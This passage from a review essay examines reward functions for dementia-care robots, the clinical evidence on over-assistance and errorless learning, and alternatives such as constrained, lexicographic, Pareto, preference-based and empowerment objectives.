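After one session, the 11 people with dementia who tried it in assisted living or memory care rated the quality of the interaction 4.5 out of 5 on average. Their carers rated positive engagement 3.7, but the carers' opinions varied widely.

Zhao and colleagues also had AI models score the recordings, and some of the scores show a risk in rewarding a robot for visible engagement. The two people who lost interest after a few rounds both scored 100% for looking at the robot or its tablet, and one of them had a positive expression in 89% of the video frames, the highest figure in the group. The woman whose answers contained the most personal memories scored 0% for positive expressions. A reward based on attention and smiles would have been higher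 for the two failed sessions than for hers.

Carers said the sessions were easier to run than ordinary reminiscence, but the study didn't measure their workload, and a carer and a researcher stayed in the room throughout. The study also excluded people without a carer willing to take part, so it can't show what the robot would do for people with little support.

### Co-STAR: a week at home

Cognitive stimulation therapy uses conversation and light puzzles to exercise memory, language and reasoning. Families can deliver it at home, but many struggle to keep it up. For *In-Home Social Robots Design for Cognitive Stimulation Therapy in Dementia Care*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2025) consulted 16 carers and professionals about a robot that could deliver the therapy instead, and tried a prototype with three professionals and five people with dementia. The consultations led to principles for the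 robot, such as asking for opinions more than facts and encouraging people instead of correcting them.

The finished robot then spent a week in each of nine homes. The participants in *Co-STAR* (Akinrintoyo and Salomons, 2026) were aged 59 to 98, and five lived alone. Beforehand, the researchers added personal details to the exercises, such as places a person had visited, but the system did not adapt after that. The robot spoke lines written in advance, and if someone gave a wrong answer, it said something like "You're close" and then gave the right one. CARESSER could have tried several milder kinds of help before giving the answer.

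This lack of adaptation mattered to some participants. A man with a doctorate found the exercises too easy and said, "One size fits all is impossible". A woman who enjoyed the harder ones said, "I like to push myself".

The nine people were supposed to do one session a day, 63 in all. They did 31, but sometimes one person did more than one in a day, so no session took place on 37 of the 63 planned occasions. Six people did at least two sessions. In a large trial of the same therapy delivered by carers, only 40% of pairs managed two sessions a week. But it is much easier to keep up sessions for a single week with a new robot than through a long course of therapy.

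The evidence on mood comes from interviews. One woman said the sessions made her laugh, and a daughter thought her mother's mood had improved. Two people lost interest during the week. The study reports no mood scale, so the size and duration of any improvement are unknown.

It also doesn't report a measure of carers' burden, but the attendance records give some indication of it. A carer was present at 16 of the 31 sessions. The most common reason for a missed session was that no carer was available (10 of 37), followed by technical failures (eight). A 98-year-old man who lived alone did no sessions because his children visited only occasionally. The robot took over the preparation and most of the talking, but many people still needed someone to unlock the tablet or encourage them to start. One daughter, who had sat through five sessions averaging 53 minutes, still found the robot "very helpful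 as a caregiver".

### No learning from rewards during care

None of these three robots learned from a reward while working with a person with dementia. CARESSER came closest, because it used people's real performance to compute a new reward function and policy between rounds, but its policy stayed fixed during each round. The other two had no reward function. The reminder systems, the Delft robot, the 2025 reminiscence robot and the shopping assistant learned only from simulated people, and COACH planned its policy in advance.

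Robots are still rare in the homes of people with dementia. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a University of New Hampshire pilot in which a wheeled robot comes into the living room of a 59-year-old man with dementia and a brain injury several times a day. It asks whether he wants to exercise and reminds him to eat lunch or drink water. According to the article, home robots that are both helpful and lifelike remain "mostly a pipe dream". Group programmes may be easier to run. *Older people with mild cognitive impairment engaged by social robot-based intervention* (Amabili, Maranesi and colleagues, 2026) tested a programme in three care settings that combined robot-guided group activities with tablet use at home, and found preliminary benefits for how people judged their own memory.

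### The therapist's time and the therapist's habits

CARESSER's main advantage is that a clinician who knows the person shapes the help the robot gives. If that help seems wrong, staff know which clinician's example it started from and can ask that clinician about it. Whether a therapist or carer should have this authority is also an ethical question.

A hand-written reward function is easier to criticise in one respect, because anyone can read that the shopping robot loses 5 points for a step of anger and object to that number. CARESSER computes new weights for each person after every round, so in practice a therapist can judge them only by watching the robot.

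The method also takes a lot of time to set up. For each person, the therapist spent about an hour on the exercises and filled in a questionnaire, and a researcher labelled the help he gave. The robot then worked for about as long as he had, with him in the room, so the study saved no staff time. A robot used for months might save more time than the setup took, but the person's abilities would change over that period, and the right target might change too.

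A more serious problem is that the program treats the therapist's level of help as correct, so if the therapist helps too much, the robot will too. Suppose the therapist points to the right token whenever a man hesitates, and the man finishes in 6 attempts. The target is now 6. If the robot gives less help and the man needs 9 attempts, the program counts this as a decline and increases the help, even though he may be able to finish with far less help if he is allowed three more mistakes.

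Two findings suggest this risk is real. The therapist in the study tended to help different people in similar ways, so his example may not have suited everyone. People also did worse with him in the afternoon than in the morning, perhaps because he was tired, and their targets would reflect that. Relatives can have similar habits. In the Co-STAR homes, they often joined in answering the robot's questions, which can make a session more sociable but leaves the person less to work out alone.

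The therapist's ratings wouldn't reveal the problem, because he would give a 5 to a robot that helped too much in exactly the way he does. A better check would be to give milder help in a few randomly chosen rounds and see whether the person still finishes without becoming upset. If so, the program could allow more attempts before it offers more help.

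## Does less help serve the person? Evidence from dementia care

A therapist who helps too much would teach CARESSER's robot to do the same. Hand-written reward functions discourage this with an assistance penalty, which assumes that unneeded help does harm. The usual argument is that people who get too much help do less for themselves and so lose abilities they could have kept, whereas minimal help preserves those abilities and may slow the disease. The evidence for the first step of this argument is fairly good, but it gets weaker with each later step.

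### Excess disability

Excess disability is loss of function beyond what the disease causes. For example, a woman with dementia has excess disability if she could still button her cardigan but someone else does it every morning. Health professionals interviewed for *Designing technology to support greater participation of people living with dementia* described how anxious relatives cause it. Some drop off groceries, so the person stops walking to the shop and loses the exercise and the company. Others do the housework while the person is still in bed, which leaves the person with nothing to do and in a low mood.

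One way to detect excess disability is to change the care and see how quickly function returns. *Improving morning care routines of nursing home residents with dementia* (Rogers, 1999) did this with 84 residents. Their average score on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point test of memory and thinking, was about 6, which indicates severe dementia. Observers recorded five days of usual morning care, then five days of care designed to draw out each resident's remaining skills, then 15 more days of the new care.

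With the new care, residents spent a larger share of the time dressing, both with and without help. They also participated more in their care overall and were less disruptive. These gains appeared within five days and lasted for the remaining three weeks. People with such severe dementia are unlikely to relearn dressing in five days, so Rogers concludes that usual care had been suppressing abilities the residents still had. The study compared each resident only with themselves, not with a separate control group, but the speed of the change makes this explanation plausible.

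*Excess disability during morning care in nursing home residents with dementia* (Rogers, 2000) compared the two kinds of care in 17 residents. The new approach replaced physical help with spoken cues and instructions. Residents did more for themselves without becoming more disruptive, and they asked for help more appropriately.

Both studies support talking a woman through putting on her cardigan instead of putting it on for her. But a robot that only talks never gives the physical help that these studies reduced. The studies don't show that asking "What comes next?" is better for her than telling her "Put your arm in the sleeve". The shopping assistant's penalties of 3 for a cue and 5 for an instruction are supposed to reflect that difference.

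### What earns a carer's attention

Carers can also encourage dependence without meaning to. Around 1980, the psychologist Margret Baltes and her colleagues began observing staff and residents in nursing homes. Staff usually responded with help and attention when residents acted dependently, for example by waiting to be dressed, but mostly didn't react when residents did things for themselves. For a lonely person, help with dressing may be the longest conversation of the day, and dressing alone means losing it. These studies concerned older residents in general, not people with dementia specifically, although Rogers also describes usual dementia care as "dependence-supportive".

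Staff respond to rewards too. *Using Behavioural Skills Training with Healthcare Staff to Promote Greater Independence* points out that managers may praise staff who finish many tasks quickly, while those who give people time to do things themselves may face criticism. The study trained three experienced care workers at a respite centre to help people stand up, drink and brush their teeth. A step counted as correct if the worker let the person do it alone, or began with the mildest prompt and waited three seconds before giving a stronger one. On average, the workers got about 53% of steps right before the training and 89% during it. The study didn't record whether the people with dementia became more independent.

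Time was the main obstacle in all three studies. Both of Rogers' studies found that supporting independence took longer than usual care, and workers at the respite centre also said that time was a problem. This is a good argument for robots, because a robot that assists one person can wait. But the shopping assistant loses 2 points for every time step, which gives it some of the same incentive to hurry that a busy care worker has.

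### Do the abilities last longer?

The quick recovery in Rogers' 1999 study is some evidence against the idea that unneeded help destroys abilities. Residents dressed themselves more within five days, so they must have kept those abilities under their usual care. They may have permanently lost other abilities during that time, but the study could not show this. To find out, researchers have to change people's care for months and then compare their abilities with those of similar people whose care stayed the same.

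A few trials have come close to testing whether less help serves the person, with disappointing results. *What do we know about nursing practice in relation to functional ability*, a review, describes a six-month Dutch trial with 87 nursing home residents with dementia. In one of the trial's programmes, nursing staff encouraged residents to do as much of their own self-care as possible. The trial found no effect on how well they performed daily activities, but its four groups had only about 22 people each, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

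Sidani, Streiner and Leclerc (2012) studied morning care that focused on residents' remaining abilities. Staff used more of the recommended strategies after this approach was introduced, but residents' outcomes did not change to a clinically important degree. Some of the strategies were associated with better functioning and more participation. These strategies may have helped, or staff may have found them easier to use with more capable residents.

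The most worrying result comes from New Zealand. Kerse, Peri and colleagues (2008), in *Does a functional activity programme improve function, quality of life, and falls*, randomised 41 care homes with 682 residents. In half of the homes, a nurse helped each resident choose a personal goal and planned daily exercises towards it, such as standing up from a chair five times. Residents in the other homes received two social visits. After a year, the programme had not improved function in residents with impaired cognition, and more of them had pronounced depressive symptoms:

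| Residents with impaired cognition | At the start | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Activity programme | 41.9% | 63.8% |
| Social visits | 38.4% | 35.9% |

This is a subgroup result on a secondary measure, so it needs confirmation. The programme also asked people to do extra exercises rather than giving them less help with what they already do. Nurses reported that 44% of residents did few or no sessions. Kerse and colleagues suggest that working towards a goal may require normal cognition. Still, the result suggests that a programme to promote independence can make people with poor cognition feel worse, and a robot whose reward has an assistance penalty but no term for mood would not account for this.

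### Does minimal help slow the disease?

Gangaraju and colleagues write that "minimal yet effective" support may contribute to slower cognitive decline and disease progression, citing a 2022 robotics conference paper. The clinical trials closest to the question did not find that such care slows the disease.

In *Targeting Functional Decline in Alzheimer Disease*, Callahan, Boustani and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 180 people living at home to good dementia care alone or the same care plus two years of occupational therapy. The therapists aimed to support what people could do for themselves. Both groups declined on a 75-point scale of daily functioning, and the therapy group finished 2.3 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 points lower to 10 points higher. Callahan and colleagues regarded about 4 points as clinically important, so the therapy could have helped, made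 no difference or done harm. Scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination fell by 2.6 points with the therapy and 1.8 points without it.

The therapy may have been too small a part of people's lives. The typical person received 21 hours of it over two years, and a family carer often gives that much help in a week. A robot that is present every day could have a much larger effect on how much help people get, but nobody has tested this in a trial.

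A larger trial is more encouraging about everyday function. *Group and individual cognitive therapies in Alzheimer's disease* (Amieva, Robert and colleagues, 2015) followed 653 people for two years. Some received individual cognitive rehabilitation, which works on everyday activities that matter to the person. They had less functional disability than people in usual care and moved into institutions six months later than they did. But neither this programme nor the two group therapies affected the trial's main outcome, the share of people who were alive without moderately severe or severe dementia after two years. Someone can therefore manage better at home while the disease advances at the same rate. The trial also tested a whole programme, so it can't show how much of the benefit, if any, came from giving less help.

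The 2019 study *Characteristics of care methods for daily life disabilities in Alzheimer's type dementia* called for long-term research into whether care can maintain or improve independence. The trial by Amieva and colleagues suggests that it can, for some people. An assistance penalty is easier to defend as a way to let people do more for themselves today than as a treatment for dementia. The trials also don't show how large the penalty should be, because none of them estimates how much ability a person loses for each unneeded prompt.

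### Preventing mistakes before they happen

There is also a case for helping early. In a teaching method called *errorless learning*, the helper prevents mistakes, for example by demonstrating each step and intervening before the person goes wrong. The idea is that people need conscious memory to recognise a mistake and correct it next time. Dementia damages this kind of memory but leaves more of the automatic kind that builds habits. A man who puts coffee in his tea may therefore forget that it was a mistake, yet be more likely to repeat it. If this is right, a robot that waits for an error before prompting may reinforce the error.

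Early evidence favoured errorless learning. *Study protocol of the multi-site randomised controlled REDALI-DEM trial* cites a meta-analysis in which people taught this way did better by an average of 0.87 standard deviations. But many of the earlier studies were small and taught artificial tasks, such as learning word lists.

The trial tested everyday tasks in people's homes. *Structured relearning of activities of daily living in dementia* (Voigt-Radloff, de Werd and colleagues, 2017) randomised 161 people in Germany with mild to moderate dementia. Each person chose two tasks they could no longer do independently, such as making a phone call or finding a television programme, and had nine one-hour training sessions.

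In the errorless group, the therapist demonstrated each step, gave continuous instructions and intervened at any sign of a coming mistake. From the sixth session, the therapist could reduce this help. The other group learned by trial and error. They tried the task alone for the first ten minutes, and the therapist stepped in only if they became irritated or frustrated. After that, the therapist asked open questions and, if these failed, gave instructions.

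Raters who didn't know which method people had learned with scored videos of the tasks from 1 to 7:

| Method and task | Before training | Week 16 | Week 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errorless, first task | 3.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Errorless, second task | 3.1 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Trial and error, first task | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Trial and error, second task | 3.9 | 4.4 | 3.9 |

Both groups improved, and the difference between them was not significant. The errorless group gained more points, but it started lower, and by week 16 the scores were nearly equal. The trial can't rule out a modest advantage for either method. It also had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from other causes.

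These results give little support to either side of the argument about help. People relearned a task whether they went ten minutes without help or received constant instruction. Neither method reduced the help they needed with other activities, so practice at making phone calls did not carry over to cooking. The therapists' opinions differed from the results, as six of the eight who answered in the errorless group thought their method was superior, compared with three of ten in the other group.

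Errorless learning also differs from constant help because the helper aims to phase the help out. The shopping assistant robot gives a cue at the start of nearly every subtask, which prevents lapses as errorless learning does, but it never phases the cues out.

Early help might still be kinder if failure upsets people. The trial is mildly reassuring on this point, because people in both groups were very satisfied with the training, averaging 1.5 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). But the therapists were watching for frustration and ready to end it, and the trial excluded people with major depression or severe behavioural problems. So the results support waiting only if the helper can tell when someone is getting upset, which robots can't yet do reliably. Speaking too soon can also upset people, as the false alarms in the 2008 handwashing trial showed.

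### The right amount depends on the stage and the task

The severity of memory loss seems to affect which method works better. Voigt-Radloff and colleagues describe an earlier review that found errorless learning especially promising for people with severe memory impairment, with mixed results in early and moderate dementia. Their own trial did not include people with severe dementia, so it doesn't contradict the review.

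The task matters too. According to *A framework for rehabilitation for older adults living with dementia*, errorless learning works better than trial and error for learning new procedures with no everyday purpose, and at least as well as trial and error for relearning everyday tasks, such as using a phone or an appliance.

According to the study of care workers, a helper should start with the mildest prompt if the person still has the skill, and add more help only as needed. If the person has lost the skill, the helper should start with full support and gradually reduce it. For example, a woman who has made tea for sixty years may need only the prompt "What goes in the cup?" But if her family buys a new kettle with a touch panel, it may be better to show her every step before she makes a mistake.

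A robot could follow this rule only if its state recorded which skills a person still has. The shopping assistant's state records whether the person is confused, but not whether the confusion is about something she has long known or never learned. The same assistance penalty would apply in both cases, although a strong prompt is too much help with a familiar skill but good teaching for a new one.

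### Spoken prompts at home

In tablet experiments by Cannings and colleagues, the form of help changed what people could do, but the experiments did not test whether people could have managed without a prompt. In the first experiment, 11 people sat at a table with ten objects and received prompts such as "Brush your teeth". Each person did 45 trials with different combinations of pictures, text, sounds and speech. Speech made the prompts more useful, while the choice between text, an icon and a photograph made no significant difference. The prompts worked in about 80% of trials for drinking water, brushing teeth and putting on a mask, but in only 53% for turning on the television, perhaps because people had to connect the television with the remote control in front of them.

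The second experiment divided handwashing and making a sandwich into one, three or seven prompts. Nine people took part, and the carer judged whether each prompt worked:

| Task | One prompt | Three prompts | Seven prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washing hands | 82% | 88% | 92% |
| Making a sandwich | 82% | 79% | 87% |

These differences were not statistically significant, but the number of prompts did affect the carers, who gave the person direct instructions more often when the tablet gave fewer prompts. If an assistance penalty counts only the robot's prompts, a robot could get a higher return by helping less while the carer helps instead.

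The best number of prompts also varied between people. With one prompt, one person left the tap dripping, while another washed their hands without difficulty. With seven, some people washed more thoroughly or put more in their sandwich, but for one woman seven prompts were over-assistance, because she was ready to rinse before the tablet prompted her to.

In both experiments, prompts worked much less often for people with severe dementia. In the one-step trials, they worked 74% to 81% of the time for people with mild or moderate dementia, but 37% of the time for those with severe dementia. In the multistep tasks, they worked more than 90% of the time for people with mild or moderate dementia and 64% of the time for those with severe dementia. The number of trials implies that only about two people in each experiment had severe dementia, so the results for that group are very uncertain.

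The third experiment tested ways to get and keep attention. Over two weeks, 17 people coloured in pictures by following six prompts a day. A tone alone was as good at getting them to start as a tone with a spoken message, and adding a flashing screen did not help. They started without help on 43% of occasions according to the video recordings and 63% according to the carers. Once they had started, a reminder every 30 seconds kept them at each step for about 453 seconds, compared with 371 without reminders. Reminders every 60 seconds did not have this effect. The extra time did not make the colouring more accurate or more complete, so a robot rewarded for keeping people at a task could give more reminders without improving the result.

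Nothing in these experiments suggests that prompts quickly make people dependent. In the third experiment, people became more accurate and used the tablet more independently as the days passed. After the second, one woman who had always made her husband's lunch planned to let him make it himself with prompts, which could reduce over-assistance in that home. But two weeks is too short to test the concern about long-term reliance raised in the Autominder paper.

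### A medication robot that adds help in steps

In 2025, Gangaraju and colleagues tested a medication robot designed to give minimal help without a reward function. Fixed rules control the sequence of events, and GPT-4o handles the conversation. The robot's three levels of assistance are a spoken reminder, a reminder with gestures, and full guidance to the bottle and through each step.

The robot is supposed to give more help only when the person needs it. The experiment did not test this, because the researchers chose the level of help in advance. Twelve healthy adults from a university, nine of them in their twenties, looked for an empty pill bottle in a cluttered laboratory and opened it. None had dementia, though six said they were familiar with dementia care, and the paper describes the participants as dementia-care stakeholders.

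In the first round, people searched for the bottle by themselves and could ask the robot for spoken hints. In the second, after a 15-minute break, the bottle was in a new place and the robot led them to it.

| Average result | Spoken hints on request | Full guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find the bottle | 91.8 seconds | 29.7 seconds |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 20.2 | 13.9 |
| Exchanges with the robot | 3 | 5.5 |

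Full guidance was three times as fast. The difference in workload is small, a little over half a point on the 10-point scale people used. Practice may explain some of it because full guidance always came second. Gangaraju and colleagues think the additional exchanges show that the robot supported people without taking over. But the guided round required people to press one button to start the navigation and another to start talking, so the procedure itself accounts for some of the increase.

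The study was also meant to measure how the level of help affected people's sense of autonomy, but the paper reports no autonomy score. So the paper can't support the claim that the robot preserves autonomy, even for healthy adults.

It does show how attractive over-assistance can look. These people could find a bottle by themselves in a minute and a half, so leading them to it was more help than they needed, yet it made the task faster and reduced their workload. A robot rewarded for either improvement would learn to lead everyone to the bottle, including people who would have found it alone.

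## How the reward functions compare

The table below compares six published reward functions for dementia care. Rudary and colleagues wrote one for reminders, and Boger and colleagues wrote one for handwashing. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues wrote one for talking about memories, and Zhao and colleagues added rewards for how the session ends. Munster and Jamshidnejad's function rewards only good mood. Yuan and colleagues' function for a shopping assistant combines mood, task and help.

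| System | What counts as success | How emotion enters | Assistance penalty | When it applies | Stopping or refusing | Who chose the numbers | An exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders, 2004 | Activities done on time | It doesn't | 0.6 per reminder | At every reminder | No penalty, but a skipped activity earns nothing | Researchers | 1 completed activity = 3.3 reminders |
| Handwashing, 2005 | A finished wash, and each new step | It doesn't | 4, 5 or 7 per prompt, 1000 for calling the carer | At every prompt or call | No penalty, but an unfinished wash misses out on 300 points | Researchers, after brief contact with carers | 1 finished wash = 75 mild prompts |
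| Memories, 2021 | Answers, above all to hard questions | −3 to +2 per round | Hidden: answers to easy questions earn less | When the person answers | No penalty, but the later rounds earn nothing | Researchers | 1 upset round instead of a cheerful one = 2.2 hard answers instead of easy ones (0.5 at the higher setting) |
| Memories, 2025 | The same, plus a complete session | The same | The same (lower setting) | The same | −200 for an early stop | Researchers | 1 early stop = 40 upset rounds instead of cheerful ones |
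| Delft companion, 2025 | A good state of mind | It is the whole reward | None | Never | No penalty unless mood suffers | Researchers | Any amount of help for any gain in mood |
| Shopping, 2025 | Completed subtasks and tasks | −5 for anger, −1 for disengagement | 1, 3 or 5 | Only when a subtask succeeds | −10 for a subtask skipped after five failures | Researchers | 1 step of anger = 1 successful instruction |

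Comparing raw weights across systems is misleading because the rewards for success differ. A moderate prompt at the sink in COACH and an instruction in the shop both carry a penalty of 5, but a finished wash earns 300 and a finished subtask earns 50, so one success offsets 60 prompts at the sink and 10 in the shop. A wash involves about six tasks, however, so COACH's reward also offsets about 10 prompts per task. Relative to the reward for each task, the two designs therefore penalize help much more similarly than they seem to.

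It may be more useful to compare the risk at which each system should speak. An advance reminder is worthwhile if the person would otherwise forget the activity more than 30% of the time. The shopping assistant should give a cue if the chance of forgetfulness or confusion is above about 19%. COACH should prompt if this raises the chance of a finished wash by at least 1.3 percentage points. These thresholds are not directly comparable, since losing track for a moment is less serious than never finishing, but a carer could still judge whether any of them seems wrong.

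Researchers chose every number in the table. Boger and colleagues based theirs on brief contact with carers, earlier trials and a look at many candidate policies. Rudary and colleagues explain their reminder penalty only by saying they prefer not to remind people unless necessary. Munster and Jamshidnejad argue that no mathematical function links emotions to success in social interaction, so they wrote common-sense rules.

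Working out exchange rates can show that a reward function doesn't rank outcomes as its designers intended. Munster and Jamshidnejad write that a change from very sad to happy should earn more than one from happy to very happy. If their reward weights the change in mood and the mood itself equally, the first change earns at most 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, and the second earns at least 2.5. The first earns more only if the change in mood has a larger weight than the mood itself.

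### Four ways weights go wrong

The shopping assistant gives a cue at the start of nearly every subtask because the penalty for giving one is too small. The penalty is 3, and it would have to be above about 8 for staying silent to score better.

COACH's penalty of 1000 for calling the carer is too large. It makes the system leave a man at the sink without calling the carer, even if he has no chance of finishing. The penalty suited the researchers' test, but it would be dangerous in a real bathroom, and another team could easily copy it from the paper with the rest of the reward function.

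In the Delft reward, mood outweighs effort, as in the choice between a song and leg exercises. Adjusting the weights would not reliably fix this, because neither part of the reward measures the benefit the exercises are meant to provide.

The reward function for the 2025 reminiscence robot gives session length more weight than the person's wish to stop. Zhao and colleagues also judge policies partly by the share of sessions that last at least 40 rounds, so a robot that kept a tired person talking would do well on both the reward and the evaluation.

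A designer can correct the first two faults by changing a number, although the right number may differ from person to person. The other two are harder to correct, because the Delft reward lacks an aim and the reminiscence reward treats a person's decision as a failure. Several alternatives to a single weighted sum each address some of these problems.

### A limit on distress

A designer can set a limit on one aim and let the robot optimise another. For example, the robot could give as little help as possible while keeping expected distress below a cap d:

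minimise E[help] subject to E[distress] ≤ d

Engineers call this a constrained Markov decision process. Suppose the man making tea gets upset 40% of the time if the robot waits, 15% if it hints and 5% if it instructs. Count a hint as 1 unit of help and an instruction as 3. If he may get upset at most 10% of the time, the best policy is to hint half the time and instruct the other half. He then gets upset 10% of the time and receives an average of 2 units of help.

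A limit of one upset in ten cups of tea still implies a weight. The same two actions tie in a weighted sum that counts one upset as 20 units of help, since 1 + 20 × 0.15 and 3 + 20 × 0.05 both equal 4. But now the program works out the 20, and the designer only has to choose the limit, which carers can discuss much more easily than a weight.

A cap also makes the robot adapt to the person. Suppose a steadier man gets upset 8% of the time if the robot waits and 2% if it hints. A robot with a cap of 10% waits, because 8% is already under the cap. A robot with a fixed weight of 20 still hints, because the penalty for hinting (1 + 20 × 0.02 = 1.4) is less than the penalty for waiting (20 × 0.08 = 1.6).

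A cap on average distress doesn't limit how the distress is spread out, so all of it could fall on one afternoon. If someone is upset 30% of the time whatever the robot does, no policy can meet a cap below 30%. If a man stays calm without ever getting his tea, the robot never has to help him, so the designer needs a second limit, such as finishing at least 80% of the cups. The robot also has to detect distress, which is as hard with a cap as with any other reward.

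None of the six systems uses such a cap. The closest is a rule in the 2021 reminiscence robot, which makes it offer a choice after two bad moments in a row, regardless of the reward. That rule responds to distress but doesn't limit how often distress occurs.

### A strict order of aims

Some aims seem too important to trade at all. A designer can rank them and let a lower aim decide only between policies that are equally good on the higher ones. If V₁, V₂ and V₃ are the expected returns for three aims, the program selects in rounds:

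1. Π₁ = the policies with the highest V₁
2. Π₂ = the policies in Π₁ with the highest V₂
3. Π₃ = the policies in Π₂ with the highest V₃

Suppose a robot helps a woman take her heart tablets, and its reward function strictly ranks her taking them first, staying calm second and getting minimal help third. If the robot reminds her every five minutes, she takes them on 98 days out of 100 and gets upset on 30. With one well-timed reminder, she takes them on 97 days and gets upset on 5. Under the strict ranking, the robot chooses the constant reminders, accepting 25 more upset days for one more dose.

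Policies rarely tie exactly on the top aim, so the lower aims hardly affect the choice. The usual remedy is to keep every policy that comes close to the best on the top aim, then use the lower aims to choose among them. If "close" means within two days out of 100, the single reminder wins. Someone still has to choose that margin, which acts as an exchange rate because it sets how much of the top aim can be given up for the lower ones.

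Ranking the robot's goals in a strict order prevents a cheerful mood from making up for a missed tablet. This suits dangers such as a stove left on better than it suits making tea, where a little more independence can justify a little more frustration. Designers still have to choose the order, which may differ between taking a tablet and playing bingo.

Something similar has already been used in people's homes. Autominder's hand-written scoring ranked critical reminders above everything else, and Rudary and colleagues mention field studies of a version with hand-written rules.

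### A choice of policies

The designer could also postpone the decision about weights. The program calculates many policies, keeps a separate score for each aim, and discards a policy only if another is at least as good on every aim and better on one. In symbols, π′ rules out π if

Vᵢ(π′) ≥ Vᵢ(π) for every aim i, and Vᵢ(π′) > Vᵢ(π) for at least one.

The policies that remain form the *Pareto front*. People can then look at them and choose. Here are some invented results for a woman who gets dressed with a robot's help, over ten mornings:

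| Policy | Mornings without instructions | Mornings without upset |
|---|---|---|
| Wait a long time | 8 | 4 |
| Hint first | 5 | 6 |
| Instruct at once | 1 | 9 |
| Talk constantly | 1 | 7 |

Talking constantly is ruled out because instructing at once serves the first aim just as well and the second better. The other three options remain, and her family might well choose the hints.

Hinting, the policy the family wanted, never scores highest under a weighted sum, whatever the weights. Let w be the weight for independence and 1 − w the weight for calm. Waiting scores 4 + 4w, hinting 6 − w and instructing 9 − 8w. Waiting beats hinting if w is above 0.40, and instructing beats hinting if w is below about 0.43, so at least one of them beats hinting at every weight.

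The robot could wait on four mornings out of seven and instruct on the other three. This would give the same independence as hinting and slightly more calm, 6.1 mornings instead of 6. But leaving a woman to struggle on some mornings and ordering her about on others is not the same as giving her a hint every morning.

This approach suits carers, who find policies easier to judge than numbers. Designers already do some of this informally. For example, the 2021 reminiscence robot had two reward settings and two policies, but only the researchers compared them.

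A family can't compare every policy. The shopping assistant has 16 states and four actions, which makes 4¹⁶ policies, or about 4.3 billion. Most are pointless, but someone has to select the few, perhaps five, that the family will compare. The scores also come from a simulated person. If the real woman gets upset more easily, the family will have chosen based on inaccurate scores. No family or person with dementia has yet picked a policy this way for any of the six systems.

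### Rewards inferred from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning, the method behind CARESSER, can also work from simple comparisons. Suppose a carer sees two recordings of a man washing his hands. In one, the robot says nothing and he is upset for one step. In the other, it gives three instructions and he stays calm. If she prefers the second, one step of upset counts for more than three instructions. If she would also rather he were upset for one step than given six instructions, it counts for less than six. These two comparisons are enough to show that she gives one step of upset the same weight as between three and six instructions.

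People aren't perfectly consistent, so the usual model treats each choice as a matter of probability:

P(she prefers B to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(R(B) − R(A))))

R is the total reward in each recording, and β is how reliably she chooses the recording with the higher reward. If an upset step counts −5 and an instruction −1, the recordings score −5 and −3. With β = 1, she prefers the calmer one about 88% of the time. The program infers the weights from her choices.

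Inferring the weights from people's choices avoids asking carers for numbers and can give each person their own weights. But the inference is only as good as its model of how people choose. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, a 2024 paper from Berkeley and Princeton, notes that people may act against their own goals, not know them, or change them. Dementia makes all three more likely. If a man puts coffee in his tea by mistake, a robot that assumes his actions reflect his preferences will infer that he likes it that way.

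People can also reward a robot directly by telling it when it has done well. Akalin and Loutfi found that most of the social robots in their survey learned from some kind of human feedback. They also report that people give less feedback as training goes on, and more praise than criticism. A robot that didn't correct for these tendencies would underestimate how much its mistakes bother people.

Inferring rewards is the only one of the five alternatives that researchers have clearly tried with people with dementia. In their study, however, Andriella and colleagues inferred the rewards from a therapist's choices, not from those of the people he was helping.

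### Rewarding influence over what happens

The last alternative doesn't need to know what the person wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) rewards an assistant for *empowerment*, which means how much a person's actions affect what happens later. The measure comes from information theory:

I(a; s⁺ | s) = E[log P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s)]

Here s is the current state, a is the person's action and s⁺ is a later state. The fraction compares the probability of s⁺ given the person's action with its probability when the action is ignored. The assistant tries to maximise the sum of these values over time, with later values discounted.

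Suppose a woman is equally likely to reach for the kettle or the juice. If she always gets the drink she reached for, her empowerment is 1 bit. If she gets the other one 20% of the time because she loses track, it falls to 0.28 bits. If the robot makes tea whatever she does, her empowerment is 0. A robot rewarded for her empowerment therefore has a reason to help her carry out her choice and no reason to take over, even without an assistance penalty.

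The same reasoning applies to stopping. If a woman is as likely to say "stop" as "go on", her words carry 1 bit of information about what happens next when the robot obeys, and 0 bits when it always talks her into staying. A reward of this kind would favour the robot that lets her go, whereas a 200-point penalty would do the opposite.

In practice, the assistant learns two predictions of the future, one that uses the person's action and one that doesn't, and gets more reward the more the action improves the prediction. The researchers tested this in Overcooked, a cooking video game, where the assistant helped a program that imitates human players. The scores were:

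| Kitchen | New method | Inferring the reward | Older empowerment method | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In one session, the assistant waited until the simulated player had put an onion in an empty pot, then added a second onion to that pot, even though another pot was nearly full. A good helper in a real kitchen might also follow the person's lead, even if that was slower.

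The paper also proves that, over a long enough horizon, more empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the average reward people can expect. The proof assumes that every possible outcome is equally likely to be a person's goal. A woman at a sink is much more likely to want clean hands than a flooded floor, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to her.

A more specific problem for dementia care is that the formula uses what the person actually does, so someone who always acts the same way has an empowerment of 0. The robot would get no reward when a woman makes tea out of long habit, as she does every afternoon, but it could get a full bit when a man picks objects at random. Yet habits are often what people with dementia keep longest, and random choices may be a sign of confusion.

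*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) instead measures a person's ability to reach many possible goals. Say the woman could make tea 90% of the time if she wanted it, and get juice 70% of the time if she wanted that. In a simplified version of the measure, she would score 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6, even if she always chose tea. This handles habits much better. But the method needs a model of how people behave when pursuing a given goal, and there is very little data on people with dementia to build one from.

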